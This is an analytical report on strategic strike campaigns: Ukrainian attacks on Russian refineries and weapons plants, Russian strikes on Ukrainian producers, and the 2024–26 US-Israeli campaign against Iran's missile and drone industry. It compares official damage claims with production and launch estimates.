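By then Russia had also used up most of its spare refining capacity. After a government meeting on 27 June, Alexander Novak, the deputy prime minister responsible for energy, said that Russia had "maxed out capacity across all oil refineries".

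The November figures confirm this. On 10 November Reuters' sources said that the affected refineries had a combined capacity of 300,000 tonnes a day, out of a national total of about 930,000. The other refineries could in theory process 630,000 tonnes a day, only 70,000 less than Russia had been processing in late October, but the sources estimated the real loss at up to 200,000 tonnes a day. Idle units now covered only about a third of the lost capacity, compared with about three-quarters earlier in 2025. Many of the units idle in late October probably could not be used because they were waiting for repair after earlier strikes.

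### Ukrainian claims and the dispute over remaining capacity

On 4 October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that its strikes had put 51% of Russia's refining capacity out of action. ABC News' *Ukraine says attacks knocked out over half of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026) says nobody could independently verify the claim. If that much capacity had stayed offline, Russia could have refined at most 3.2 million barrels a day, but Kpler put the October average at more than 4 million. Russia's official statistics agency, Rosstat, reported that output of coke and oil products in September was 17% lower than a year earlier. September 2025 had also been a bad month, so the fall from normal output was probably closer to a quarter.

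The ministry may have counted the full capacity of every refinery Ukraine had hit. The defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, spoke of "fifty-one percent of struck refining capacity", which could mean capacity that drones had hit or capacity that had stopped working.

In mid-November President Zelensky gave a figure of 55%, according to YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026). That fits the industry estimates much better. If Russia was processing 400,000 tonnes a day and had capacity for 930,000, then 57% of its capacity was idle. But about a quarter had already been idle in late October, so output had fallen by about 45% since then. Russia also normally leaves at least 17% of its capacity idle, so the strikes had not necessarily disabled the full 57%.

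Meduza's *Is Russia’s fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in August between two Russian commentators. Vakulenko, of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, said refining had fallen by 25–28%. The economic commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev called this "nonsense" and said the strikes had knocked out 65–70%. He also said optimistic assessments helped prolong the war.

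In reply, Vakulenko estimated that petrol output had fallen by 24–36%, from 3.5 million tonnes in March to 2.25–2.65 million in July, and diesel output by 27–32%, from 7.7 million to 5.2–5.6 million. He said that if Russia were making only 27% of its April petrol output, as Shiryaev claimed, no petrol would be reaching ordinary Russians. He also rejected Shiryaev's claim that refiners could not replace damaged units, since Russian factories made most of them.

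Later estimates support Vakulenko. Kpler estimated that refining averaged 3.8 million barrels a day over the summer, 28% below the 5.3 million of June 2025. A loss of 65–70% would have left less than 2 million, and refining did not fall that low even in November. The recovery to 5 million barrels a day by the end of October also shows that crews could repair much of the damage. Shiryaev's argument that Ukraine could cause a much worse shortage by continuing its attacks was stronger. Vakulenko had also said that heavier attacks could make shortages worse, but declined to predict when.

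### Russia's countermeasures

The Russian government tried to keep refineries running by speeding up repairs and postponing scheduled maintenance. Postponing maintenance keeps output up for a few months but makes later breakdowns more likely. Sanctions made Western spare parts hard to obtain, so refiners used Russian and Chinese ones.

Refiners also made more petrol from the same amount of oil. They had previously left about a third of the light liquids from their columns out of petrol and exported most of that third as a raw material for chemicals. In autumn 2025 the government let them sell petrol of a lower environmental standard, so they could put more of these liquids into it. The Insider's estimates for June 2026 show the effect: refining was 25–28% lower than a year earlier, but petrol output was only 15% lower.

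Export bans kept more fuel in Russia. Russia banned petrol exports in April 2026, jet fuel exports in June and diesel exports in July, and later extended the petrol and diesel bans to 31 January 2027, with some exceptions for diesel. The diesel ban could keep back far more fuel than the other two, because Russia had exported about half of its diesel.

In November Rosneft, which owns the largest chain of filling stations in St Petersburg, limited customers there to 30 litres of petrol or 50 litres of diesel at a time. By 1 December Gazprom Neft had imposed a nationwide limit of 60 litres of petrol at staffed stations and 40 at automated ones, according to Meduza's *Gazprom Neft, the oil arm of Russia’s state gas giant* (2026).

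Russia also imported more fuel. In November it received 370,000 tonnes by sea and 130,000 from Belarus. Filling stations in St Petersburg sold fuel from Egypt, which had agreed to buy 9 million barrels of Russian oil. Government subsidies had at first discouraged imports, because they made petrol up to 30 roubles a litre cheaper than its market value and foreign sellers could not claim them. The government later extended the subsidies to importers. The Insider warns that seaborne imports depend on a few ports, which Ukraine could also attack.

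Air defence has been less effective. In June President Putin called for much faster production of air defence systems, but Russia has dozens of large industrial complexes to protect. Drones hit the Moscow refinery despite several rings of defences. Ukraine can redirect its drones to a poorly defended refinery faster than Russia can move its air defences. Refineries have put up nets and improvised covers, which had already proved useful at the front.

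Putin has also supported a network of small refineries, arguing that a wider network is harder to damage. But The Insider expects that building enough of them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of roubles.

### Effects on motorists and state revenue

By July 2026 The Insider had recorded fuel shortages, disruption or sales limits in 88 of the 89 regions that Russia controls. Drivers waited for hours, and taxi fleets lost 5–20% of their drivers because working no longer paid. In the Vladimir region, refuse lorries with 200-litre tanks could buy only 20 litres at a time. Loggers near Moscow reported paying as much as 200 roubles for a litre of diesel.

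Shortages returned in November. In drivers' reports to a Russian app, the share of filling stations with petrol fell from 90% on 10 November to 49% on the 29th, according to Meduza's *Gasoline shortages return to Russia amid renewed Ukrainian strikes on oil refineries* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide, since drivers have more reason to report when they cannot find fuel. Vakulenko had warned in August against drawing broad conclusions from a similar app.

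Estimates of the petrol shortage in November also differ widely. Reuters' sources put output for the month at 2.5 million tonnes and demand at up to 3.1 million, a shortfall of up to about 20%. Charter'97's *Russia Is Short Of Every Other Liter Of Gasoline* (2026) cites an analyst at RAND, an American research institute, who estimated that refineries were making 506,000 barrels a day when the country needed 895,000, a shortfall of 43%.

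The two estimates of demand are almost the same, since a tonne of petrol is about 8.5 barrels and 895,000 barrels a day is about 3.2 million tonnes a month. The estimates of output differ, perhaps partly because they cover different periods. Reuters' figure is for the whole month, whereas the RAND analyst estimated what the refineries still running could make after the November attacks.

On Reuters' figures, Russia was about 600,000 tonnes short of petrol and imported 500,000 tonnes of fuel. Some of that fuel was diesel, so imports still left a petrol shortage of more than 100,000 tonnes. On 29 November Novak admitted there was a shortage but said people were not yet feeling its effects.

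The campaign has probably reduced state revenue less than it has reduced refining, because Russia can export crude oil it cannot refine. In September 2025 export earnings from oil products fell by $0.4 billion from the previous month, but higher earnings from crude made up for half of that, so total oil export revenue fell by only $0.2 billion, to $13.4 billion. In spring 2026 the war with Iran raised oil prices, so Russia earned more from each barrel it exported even as drones were damaging its refineries. The price of its export crude reached $125 a barrel in April.

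But crude usually sells for less than the fuels made from it, and Russia now has to pay for imported fuel, repairs and subsidies. It was once the world's second-largest diesel exporter, but in October and November 2026 it imported more diesel than in the same months of any year since at least 2006. On 1 October Putin said the strikes had cost the country about 1% of its GDP.

### Effects on the army

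There is much less evidence that the refinery strikes have weakened Russia's army. In July, The Insider found no confirmation that the strikes had directly limited the army's operations. It estimated that the army needs 2–4 million tonnes of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a year, or 2–5% of domestic consumption. The higher figure is about 11,000 tonnes a day, while Russian refineries were processing about 400,000 tonnes of crude a day at their lowest point in November. The government can therefore supply the army first and leave the shortage to civilians, as Olson's argument would predict.

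Local shortages could still affect military supply, because in June they were worst near the fighting, in Crimea, other occupied parts of Ukraine and nearby Russian regions. But these reports are about petrol for civilian drivers, and the army has its own supplies and priority over civilians.

Diesel may become a bigger problem in winter, because Russia then needs diesel that works at –30°C and has traditionally made little of it. A source familiar with the statistics told Bloomberg that diesel output for most of November was more than 35% lower than in the same period of 2023. If refineries normally made about 230,000 tonnes a day, as in 2025, output had fallen below 150,000, or about 55 million tonnes a year. Domestic demand is 46–54 million tonnes, so Russia had almost no surplus left and could run short if output fell further. Even then, the government could cut supplies to hauliers and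 farmers before cutting the army's.

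## Strikes on weapons plants in Russia and Ukraine, 2022–26

Ukraine also attacks the factories that make Russia's drones, missiles and explosives. Lost weapons production should hurt Russian forces more directly than a petrol shortage, which the government can ease by taking fuel from civilians. Yet Russia's drone output grew enormously during these attacks, and its ballistic missile launches more than tripled between April and July 2026. Russia has also bombed Ukrainian weapons makers and power stations, but Ukraine's drone industry has grown from very little to a claimed capacity of millions of drones a year.

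### Why a factory is harder to disable than a refinery

Ukraine turned to weapons plants in the spring of 2025, when both sides paused attacks on energy sites. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones vs Russian defence industrial base* (2025) counted the drone hits that analysts could confirm from videos and satellite images. Between 1 January and 19 March, 24 of 32 hits were on energy sites and seven on the arms industry. From then until the end of June, 19 of 24 were on the arms industry and none on energy. The rate of confirmed hits fell from about 2.9 a week to 1.6, and the weapons plants were much harder to put out of action than the energy sites.

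A refinery's units share pipes full of hot, flammable oil, so a small explosion can start a fire that shuts down the whole site. Most weapons plants have nothing comparable that would spread damage. At the Uralvagonzavod tank works in the Urals, the main assembly lines are surrounded by less important buildings, with concrete firewalls between them. The plant has at least two boiler houses and three parallel pipelines, so it can lose one of either and keep working. Machine tools are heavy and robust, and many survive an explosion that wrecks the roof above them, as they did at German aircraft plants during Big Week.

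Ukraine's early long-range drones carried only a few tens of kilograms of explosive because their designers used most of the available weight for fuel. Euromaidan Press' *For two years, Ukraine’s strikes barely scratched Russia’s war factories* (2026) explains that a warhead this small did little harm if it missed a machine by a few feet or exploded on the other side of a wall. The newer Flamingo cruise missile carries 1,150 kg and can fly 3,000 km.

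In the open, the distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive. A Flamingo's warhead is 23 times as heavy as a 50 kg one, so it should do the same damage at about 2.8 times the distance, and so across over eight times the floor area. It can also break through a roof and explode inside the building.

Missiles still have to get past the defences around a plant. Russia has put short-range air defence systems on mounds and towers beside important plants, and hung nets over and around their workshops. By late February 2026 Ukraine had fired about 16 Flamingo missiles, and only four had done damage. At $500,000 per missile, each damaging hit cost about $2 million.

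### The Alabuga drone factory

Russia makes most of its Shahed-type attack drones, based on an Iranian design, in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km from Ukraine. Ukrainian aircraft reached the zone in April 2024 but did not hit the drone factory directly. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American research group, suggested that metal cages on the roofs of the two main halls might explain this. That December, Ukrainian intelligence claimed that a warehouse full of drone parts had been destroyed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian Shahed drone parts warehouse destroyed in Tatarstan, per Ukrainian intelligence* (2024). After another attack in April 2025, the institute found a crater about 15 metres across in satellite images, but no damage to the buildings where Russia makes the drones.

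There is no good evidence that these attacks ever stopped production. The site had two buildings under construction in late 2021 and up to 116 by early 2026, according to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a study of satellite images by an American think tank. The images cannot confirm how many drones the factory makes, but the reported figures have risen steeply:

| Period | What the estimate covers | Drones a month |
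|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Shahed-type drones, Alabuga | 230 |
| January–September 2024 | Shahed-type drones, Alabuga | 640 |
| Early 2026 | Attack drones, Alabuga | More than 5,500 |
| October 2026 | Drones, all Russian plants | About 10,000 |

The first two figures are averages based on totals in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant*, and the third comes from CSIS. The last figure is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*.

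Drone launches are easier to count than drone production because the drones have to fly over Ukraine. In the summer of 2025 Russia launched nearly 12,000 Shaheds in three months, but by the end of August it was launching only several dozen a day. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, attributed the drop to Ukrainian strikes on factories and supply lines. But Russia launched about 5,300 in October, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*, and the Institute for Science and International Security counted 5,447 in November and 5,131 in December, all well above the summer's monthly average of about 4,000. Russia may have been saving drones for larger raids, and if the strikes did cause the August lull, their effect wore off within about two months.

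### The Votkinsk missile plant and the Bryansk chip plant

The Votkinsk plant, 1,400 km from the front, makes Iskander ballistic missiles. On 20 February 2026 a single Flamingo missile got through its defences and blew a 30-by-24-metre hole in a workshop roof, according to Euromaidan Press' *Everyone doubted Ukraine’s Flamingo missile*. The head of the region confirmed an attack on a facility there, according to DW. Analysts used satellite images to identify the building as workshop 19, which shapes and coats missile casings, but Ukraine's General Staff said the strike had destroyed workshop 22, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine's General Staff verifies Flamingo hit on Russia's Votkinsk plant workshop*.

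The missile expert Fabian Hoffmann thought the damage could slow several assembly lines, because the workshop supplied parts for more than one type of missile. But the plant probably had large stocks of those parts, and other firms might be able to make them. He expected longer-term recovery to depend on how soon Russia could replace its imported precision machines, probably with Chinese ones. Nobody has publicly established how long the workshop was idle.

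The evidence of lasting damage is better for Kremniy El, a plant in the western city of Bryansk that makes microchips for missiles. The plant itself announced that it had suspended work after six drones hit it in January 2025, according to The Insider's *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack*. It evidently recovered, since The Kyiv Independent reports that none of six drone raids did critical damage.

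On 10 March 2026 Ukraine struck the Kremniy El chip plant with British-supplied Storm Shadow missiles, whose 450 kg warheads break into a building before exploding. At least five hit the main production building, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant*. A chip plant is more delicate than a machine shop because smoke and dust can ruin equipment that the explosion didn't damage.

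Ukraine's General Staff said the plant had stopped working, and RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026) suggested the shortage could last that long. Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* cited a partisan group's report that production had not resumed. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk*, an investigation based on public sources, concluded only that capacity had fallen significantly. These accounts are all Ukrainian, but the satellite images and the earlier raids make serious damage very likely.

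Repeated strikes on VNIIR-Progress, a plant in Cheboksary that makes satellite-navigation antennas for Russian drones, missiles and guided bombs, disrupted production but did not clearly end it. Charter 97's *Fire At VNIIR-Progress* reports that production stopped in at least one building after a drone strike in June 2025, and that the regional head said that July it was still suspended. Two Flamingo missiles hit the plant in June 2026. The Public's *‘Flamingo’ strike on VNIIR-Progress* reports an assessment that the plant had not stopped completely and that Russia could try Chinese antennas instead, though a sudden switch might cause long delays.

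### Missile production after the strikes

Russia fired 61 ballistic missiles in April 2026, 107 in May, 134 in June and 198 in July, according to Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence. In an August interview with RBC-Ukraine, *Russia's missile plan is on track*, he also said that Russia was making its main types of missile at 110–120% of the planned rate. In July, for example, it made 87 Kh-101 cruise missiles against a target of 72.

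By November his agency estimated that Russia could make more than 200 missiles a month, up to 110 of them ballistic (Terajima 2026, *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic, cruise missiles per month*). Later that month Ukraine's defence ministry said that Russia was making a ballistic missile every five hours (RBC-Ukraine, *One ballistic missile per five hours*). That rate would give 144 a month, about 30% more than the agency's upper figure.

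These estimates are not independent. Ukraine has a reason to emphasise the threat, because it wants more air defence missiles from its allies, but also a reason to show that its own strikes work. The rise in launches supports Ukraine's view that Russia's missile supply was growing, although some of the missiles fired could have come from stock.

Stocks could have hidden a loss of Iskander production for only a short time. Ukraine estimated that Russia had up to 700 ballistic missiles in October 2026, but only about 115 were Iskander-Ms. Russia planned to make up to 700 Iskander-Ms during the year, or about 58 a month, according to Texty's *How Many Ballistic Missiles Can Russia Fire at Ukraine in a Month* (2026). The stock therefore equalled about two months' production. If it was about as small in February, a complete halt at Votkinsk should have reduced Iskander launches by the summer.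 A smaller loss might not show in the launch totals, however, because they also include other missiles, and Russia had more than doubled its output of one of them, the RM-48U.

Russia also suspended production of two other missiles in April, the Kinzhal and the Kh-32, and used the money and components to make more of the types it considered more accurate. The damage at Votkinsk may have contributed to this decision, since the plant apparently also supplies parts for the Kinzhal, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

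Missile output might have grown faster without the strikes. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* reports that Western officials privately expected the strikes to slow production, raise its cost and force Russia to disperse it, but not to stop it. That is plausible, but measuring the loss would require records from individual plants, and none are public. No Ukrainian strike has demonstrably reduced the number of drones or missiles reaching Russian forces.

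### Explosives and imported parts

The Sverdlov plant in Dzerzhinsk fills aerial bombs and makes explosives that no other Russian factory produces, according to *One Russian plant makes explosives no other factory in the country does* (Zoria, 2026). Ukraine attacked it on 4 December 2026, for at least the third time that year. The General Staff reported explosions and a fire but gave no assessment of the damage, according to *Ukraine strikes one of Russia’s largest explosives manufacturers* (James, 2026). Russian officials admitted damage to two industrial sites without naming them. It is therefore unknown whether work stopped, and if so for how long, or whether the army received fewer shells.

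The acids used to make explosives may be a better target. Russian factories need concentrated nitric acid, or a mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids, to make nitrocellulose, an ingredient of ammunition propellant. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that one plant, at Berezniki, makes all of the mixture, and that only Berezniki and Novomoskovsk make the concentrated acid in large quantities. It expects that a major disruption at these plants would seriously interrupt ammunition production across Russia. Acid plants also have exposed tanks and pipes, so they are probably easier to damage than machine shops. But like earlier forecasts about German ball bearings, this one depends on the size of stocks and the availability of imports.

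Over two days in October 2026, Ukraine struck more of these suppliers: two synthetic rubber plants whose products go into rocket fuel, a titanium producer, an electronics firm and the Energia battery plant in Yelets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Takes Five Hits in Just Two Days*. Drones had already hit Energia in July 2025 despite its anti-drone nets, evidently without closing it for good. UNN's *The Achilles heel of the Iskanders* (2026) counts six damaged makers of rocket-fuel ingredients but does not expect an immediate fall in Russian attacks.

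Shortages of imported parts could do more harm than damaged buildings. A missing chip or engine stops every production line that needs it, while a wrecked hall stops work in only one place, and its machines may be movable. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*, Russia could not keep up its production of Shahed-type drones without Chinese parts. RUSI, a British defence research institute, found that Russia's output of combat aircraft had risen slightly during the war, and that disruptions to production came largely from late deliveries of sub-systems.

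Ukraine cannot bomb factories in China, just as the United States could not bomb the Soviet and Chinese plants that supplied North Vietnam. Ukraine and its allies have to rely on sanctions and pressure on the firms that trade in these parts.

### Russian attacks on Ukrainian weapons makers

Ukraine had only a limited drone industry when the full-scale war began. With government support and many private firms, it built up decentralised production and now claims that it can make millions of drones a year, according to JISS's *The Next Strategic Target*. That figure is for capacity, not deliveries. Nearly all of these drones must be small, short-range models, since Ukraine planned to make only about 30,000 long-range attack drones in 2025.

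Workers can assemble small drones with light tools in ordinary buildings, so Russia would have to find and hit many workshops to reduce drone output much. It has had more success against larger plants. In July 2026 a missile destroyed an American-owned factory in Kyiv that made attack drones, according to OECD's *Russian Missile Strike Destroys AI Drone Factory in Kyiv* (2026). Strikes also closed a German-backed car-wiring plant in the Zhytomyr region and put 3,600 jobs at risk, according to Mukhina's *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine’s biggest aid backer* (2026). That plant did not make weapons, so its closure reduced wages and tax revenue rather than drone output.

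Neither government publishes a reliable total of the equipment it has lost, and there are few figures for the cost of moving production. Dispersal probably also lowers the quality of what Ukraine produces. German aircraft makers found that workshops need more inspection when they buy different parts and test their products in different ways. Faulty drones are wasted but still count as output.

Some firms have also placed part of their supply chains abroad. Fire Point, which makes the Flamingo missile, uses suppliers in NATO countries as well as in Ukraine, according to SLDinfo's *Flamingo and the Future of the Missile Industrial Base*. Russia cannot bomb the suppliers in NATO countries without risking war with the alliance, but Ukraine has to wait for their deliveries.

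Attacks on the power supply can disrupt workshops that Russia has not found. Attacks on 8 January 2026 left more than 800,000 consumers in the Dnipropetrovsk region without electricity, and the Zaporizhstal steelworks suspended production, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. On 3 November, Russia carried out its largest attack of the year on Ukraine's energy system, hitting power stations, substations and transmission equipment in nine regions. A small workshop can run on a generator, at a higher cost, but a steelworks generally cannot. *The Arsenal as the Battlefield* (Hacker, Malandrino and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the energy industry has bought counter-drone systems and hardened its sites. No public figures show how much drone production Ukraine has lost to power cuts.

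The Russian strike on production of the Flamingo missile is the clearest case of a strike that may have kept weapons from being used. Fire Point had promised to make more than 2,000 missiles a year, but Ukraine fired only about 16 in the first nine months after combat trials began. President Zelensky later revealed that the strike had forced the company to repair and move the assembly line. This must have reduced production somewhat, but nobody has published by how much. The strike was probably only one cause of the delay, because outside experts had doubted the company's targets from the start and the missile's navigation system took a year to work properly.

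*Factory Unpacking* (Leonova 2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia claimed to have destroyed workshops that made Flamingo missiles and long-range drones. About two weeks later Ukrainian FP-1 drones, also made by Fire Point, set fire to the rubber plant in Omsk, 2,500 km away. These drones may have come from stock, but heavy Ukrainian attacks on refineries in November show that Russia had not cut off Ukraine's supply of long-range weapons.

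## The campaign against Iran's missile and drone industry, 2024–26

The United States and Israel could attack Iran's factories much more freely than Russia and Ukraine can attack each other's, which are protected by working air defences. In three rounds of strikes between October 2024 and April 2026, they attacked Iran's missile and drone industry at every stage from raw materials to final assembly, and American officials declared the industry destroyed. By November 2026, seven months after the factory strikes stopped, Western intelligence reportedly put Iran's output at up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half the prewar rate.

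### The Israeli strikes of 2024 and 2025

Most of the missiles that Iran makes to reach Israel burn solid propellant. Workers have to mix the propellant in large machines called planetary mixers. They then pour it into motor casings in underground pits and heat it for days until it hardens. Israel seems to have regarded the mixers as the bottleneck in production.

In October 2024, Israel used about 100 aircraft to attack around 20 locations, according to Carl's *Israeli Retaliatory Strikes on Iran*. The strikes hit missile and drone plants as well as air defences. Israel attacked again in June 2025 and lost no manned aircraft in the twelve-day campaign. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* describes strikes on more planetary mixers, a factory for missile navigation systems, plants making raw materials for rocket motors, and HESA, a state company that builds attack drones.

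Iran soon began to rebuild. *Fearing Another War with Israel, Iran Begins Rebuilding Missile Sites* (Gambrell, 2025) used satellite images to identify construction at the solid-fuel plants at Parchin and Shahroud, but Iran did not seem to have replaced the mixers it lost in 2024. On 29 September 2025, 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, a raw material for solid propellant, arrived from China, according to *Iran rebuilding its ballistic missile program* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2025). In December a senior Israeli officer told a parliamentary committee that Iran had resumed large-scale production of ballistic missiles (Vilches Arguello, 2025, *Iran Accelerates Ballistic Missile Production, Israel Warns*).

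If the officer was right, the loss of the mixers delayed Iran by months at most. Iran may have bought new mixers, kept some hidden or found another way to mix propellant, but the public evidence does not show which.

### How many missiles Iran could make

A US intelligence official estimated that Iran was making 50 ballistic missiles a month before the June 2025 war, while Israeli intelligence estimated 240. Parkin's *Always Be Casting* attributes most of the gap to the newest production lines, which only the Israelis seem to have counted, and to different assumptions about how long a motor takes to harden.

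Hardening is the slowest step in making a solid-fuel missile, so Parkin counted the pits in which it takes place. Construction images suggested 44 to 50 pits large enough for missiles that could reach Israel. If each motor takes ten days to harden, Iran could cast 44 × 31/10 = 136 motors in a 31-day month with 44 pits. With 50 pits and about a week per motor, it could cast about 217, and liquid-fuel missiles would bring the total close to the Israeli figure.

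Parkin then left out the newest pits and assumed a slower process, which gave 62 to 95 motors a month. This was still more than the American estimate of 50, so he concluded that the Americans were probably estimating Iran's actual production rather than its capacity. The hardening times are his weakest assumption, because they come mostly from laboratory tests on small samples. If Iran can cast two motors in one pit, the capacity doubles.

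Iran may therefore have had up to four times as much casting capacity as it was using. Most of the casting pits were at Shahroud, which Israel left largely untouched in June 2025. Iran could use the spare capacity only if it could also get enough chemicals, guidance systems and other parts, but the surplus meant that an attacker could destroy many pits without reducing output.

### Operation Epic Fury

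The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American operation was called Epic Fury, and President Trump promised to "raze their missile industry to the ground". Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the operation partly by saying that Iran was making about 100 missiles a month while the United States made six or seven of the interceptors that shoot them down. In CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026), a discussion held six days into the war, the missile defence analyst Tom Karako found this reason especially convincing. He thought Rubio was probably counting only one type of interceptor, but agreed that Iran was building missiles much faster than the United States was building interceptors.

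Cooper (2026), the American commander, reports in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* that his forces carried out more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days. More than 1,450 of them, or about 11%, hit weapons factories. About 1,250 others hit stored missiles and drones and the units that launched them.

*Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) gives the fullest public count of the industrial targets. Lamson, a former CIA analyst, found that between 2024 and 2026 the two countries attacked more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry, almost 20 in the cruise missile industry, more than 20 in the drone industry, and dozens of supporting sites. The attackers concentrated on what they took to be bottlenecks: propulsion, guidance and control, warheads, airframes, launchers and final assembly. They also bombed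 universities that helped to design weapons, and civilian plants that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium.

A long halt in making any one essential part should eventually stop missile production. The planners attacked production of all the essential parts, which reduced the risk of having chosen the wrong one, as they may have done with the mixers. But this also spread the strikes over many more sites.

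A ceasefire took effect on 7 April, though the US Navy continued to blockade Iranian ports, according to CBS News. *The US is striking Iran again* (Yeung and Lendon, 2026) describes American and Iranian forces striking each other again by July, but Lamson dates the end of the attacks on the missile and drone industries to April. The campaign therefore tested the effect of one heavy blow against those industries rather than repeated strikes on each plant as it reopened, like the Allied raids on Leuna.

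Thirteen American service members died in the operation. The United States and its partners shot down more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 drones, and each interception used up weapons that take time to replace. By May the US military had depleted its stocks of many critical munitions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Damage claims and intelligence assessments

Cooper said in a written statement on 19 May that US forces had "damaged or destroyed" over 85% of Iran's ballistic missile, drone and naval industry. At the hearing that day, he said they had destroyed 90% of the defence industrial base, "ensuring Iran cannot reconstitute for years". His spoken claim is much stronger because he counted damaged plants as destroyed.

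In April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the strikes had "finished completely destroying" the industrial base and that Iran could no longer build missiles or drones. By November he was saying that 80% of the base was gone, according to MTV Lebanon's *50 صاروخًا شهريًّا... كم تبقّى من ترسانة إيران؟*. None of the officials who gave percentages published the method behind them.

American intelligence agencies were much less optimistic. Cohen and Bertrand, in *Iran rebuilding military industrial base faster than expected, already producing drones*, cite four people familiar with the assessments. Iran had restarted some drone production within six weeks of the ceasefire, and one official said it had "exceeded all timelines" for recovery. Another source thought the damage had set the industry back by months, not years. Israeli assessments reported by The Algemeiner (2026) also concluded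 that Iran had resumed limited production of missiles, launchers and air defence systems, using surviving components.

Cooper rejected reports that Iran had kept most of its missiles and launchers. He told senators that the numbers he had seen in public sources "are not accurate", according to Medill. He did not give them other numbers.

In one of several new estimates that appeared in November, a Western official said that Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month (Croucher 2026, *How Iran can still build missiles*). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* describes the same figure as Iran's production capacity, in which case actual output could be lower.

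The figures in circulation also measure different things:

| Measure | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, drone and naval industry damaged or destroyed | Over 85% | Cooper, May |
| Prewar missile stock remaining | About 70% | The Jerusalem Post, May |
| Underground missile sites at least partly working | 90% | The Jerusalem Post, May |
| Missile launchers surviving, including buried ones | About two-thirds | Cohen and Bertrand, May |
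| Drone capability remaining | About 50% | Cohen and Bertrand, May |
| Monthly missile production compared with prewar | Up to about half | Croucher, November |
| Ballistic missiles remaining | 1,500–2,500 (low confidence) | Croucher, November |

Iran could lose most of its factories and still keep most of its missiles, because it stored many of them in tunnels. Bombs often closed the entrances without destroying the weapons inside, and crews dug the weapons out during the ceasefire. In April, American intelligence agencies estimated that about half the launchers had survived. They later raised the estimate to two-thirds, partly because Iran had had time to dig launchers out.

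Unused capacity can also explain why output fell less than capacity did. Suppose that in February 2026 Iran could cast 217 motors a month, Parkin's upper estimate, but was making only 100 missiles a month. If the strikes destroyed 80 to 85% of the casting capacity, Iran could still cast about 33 to 43 motors a month. Output would then fall by 57 to 67%, not far from the reported fall of half. This example assumes that casting was the only limit on production, and no public evidence shows how many casting pits still work.

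### Assembling missiles from stored parts

The missiles Iran is assembling in late 2026 may contain few newly made parts. In September, American and Middle Eastern officials said Iran was assembling liquid- and solid-fuel missiles underground from stockpiled components, according to Newsquawk's *Iran is reportedly producing ballistic missiles again, reports WSJ*. Assembly requires space, skilled workers and test equipment, but not a working propellant mixer or carbon-fibre plant.

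Stored parts can hide damage to the plants that made them, as stocks of bearings did after the raids on Schweinfurt, but only until the scarcest part runs out. Suppose Iran has 1,000 airframes, 800 guidance sets and 400 motors in store. It can assemble 50 missiles a month for eight months, and an observer who counts finished missiles will see no decline. In the ninth month production stops unless new motors are available, even though 600 airframes and 400 guidance sets remain.

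Lamson estimates that Iran could assemble hundreds or perhaps thousands of missiles and drones from prewar parts. He thinks Iranian claims of uninterrupted production are probably bluster and at most reflect this kind of assembly. To make new missiles in quantity or design better ones, Iran would have to rebuild its suppliers. iNews24, a South Korean news site, reports that the strikes damaged the industrial mixers for solid fuel and the chemical plants that make liquid propellant.

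Underground factories could change this, but there is little public evidence about them. In August, Behnam Ben Taleblu's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Ballistic Missile Production Capacity?* (Real Clear Defense, 2026) found no significant public evidence that Iran had repaired its surface plants or built copies of them deep underground. He warned that Iranian claims might be deliberate deception. The officials who described underground assembly in September also said that Iran was building new production sites underground. Satellites can photograph a tunnel entrance but not the machines behind it, so estimates of this work depend on secret intelligence.

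Drones are easier to replace than missiles. Kasapoğlu expects Iran's dispersed drone industry to recover far more quickly than its missile industry, and according to one American estimate, Iran could fully restore its ability to launch drone attacks in as little as six months from the spring of 2026. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* cites leaked company documents alleging that every Iranian drone plant has two replacement sites. If so, destroying one of the three sites may not reduce output at all.

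Estimates of Iran's recovery time range from months to years partly because they cover different weapons and different kinds of recovery. Iran may need only months to restore drone production and missile assembly, but years to replace a network of specialised suppliers.

### Foreign suppliers and the blockade

Iran has long tried to make its own weapons but still buys many of the parts, materials and machines abroad. CSIS expects Iran's most urgent needs to include drone electronics, drone engines and computer-controlled machine tools for cutting metal precisely. A Russian delegation estimated in 2022 that Iran could make about 5,000 engines a year for its Shahed-136 drone but only 500 airframes, and even that production depended on imported components.

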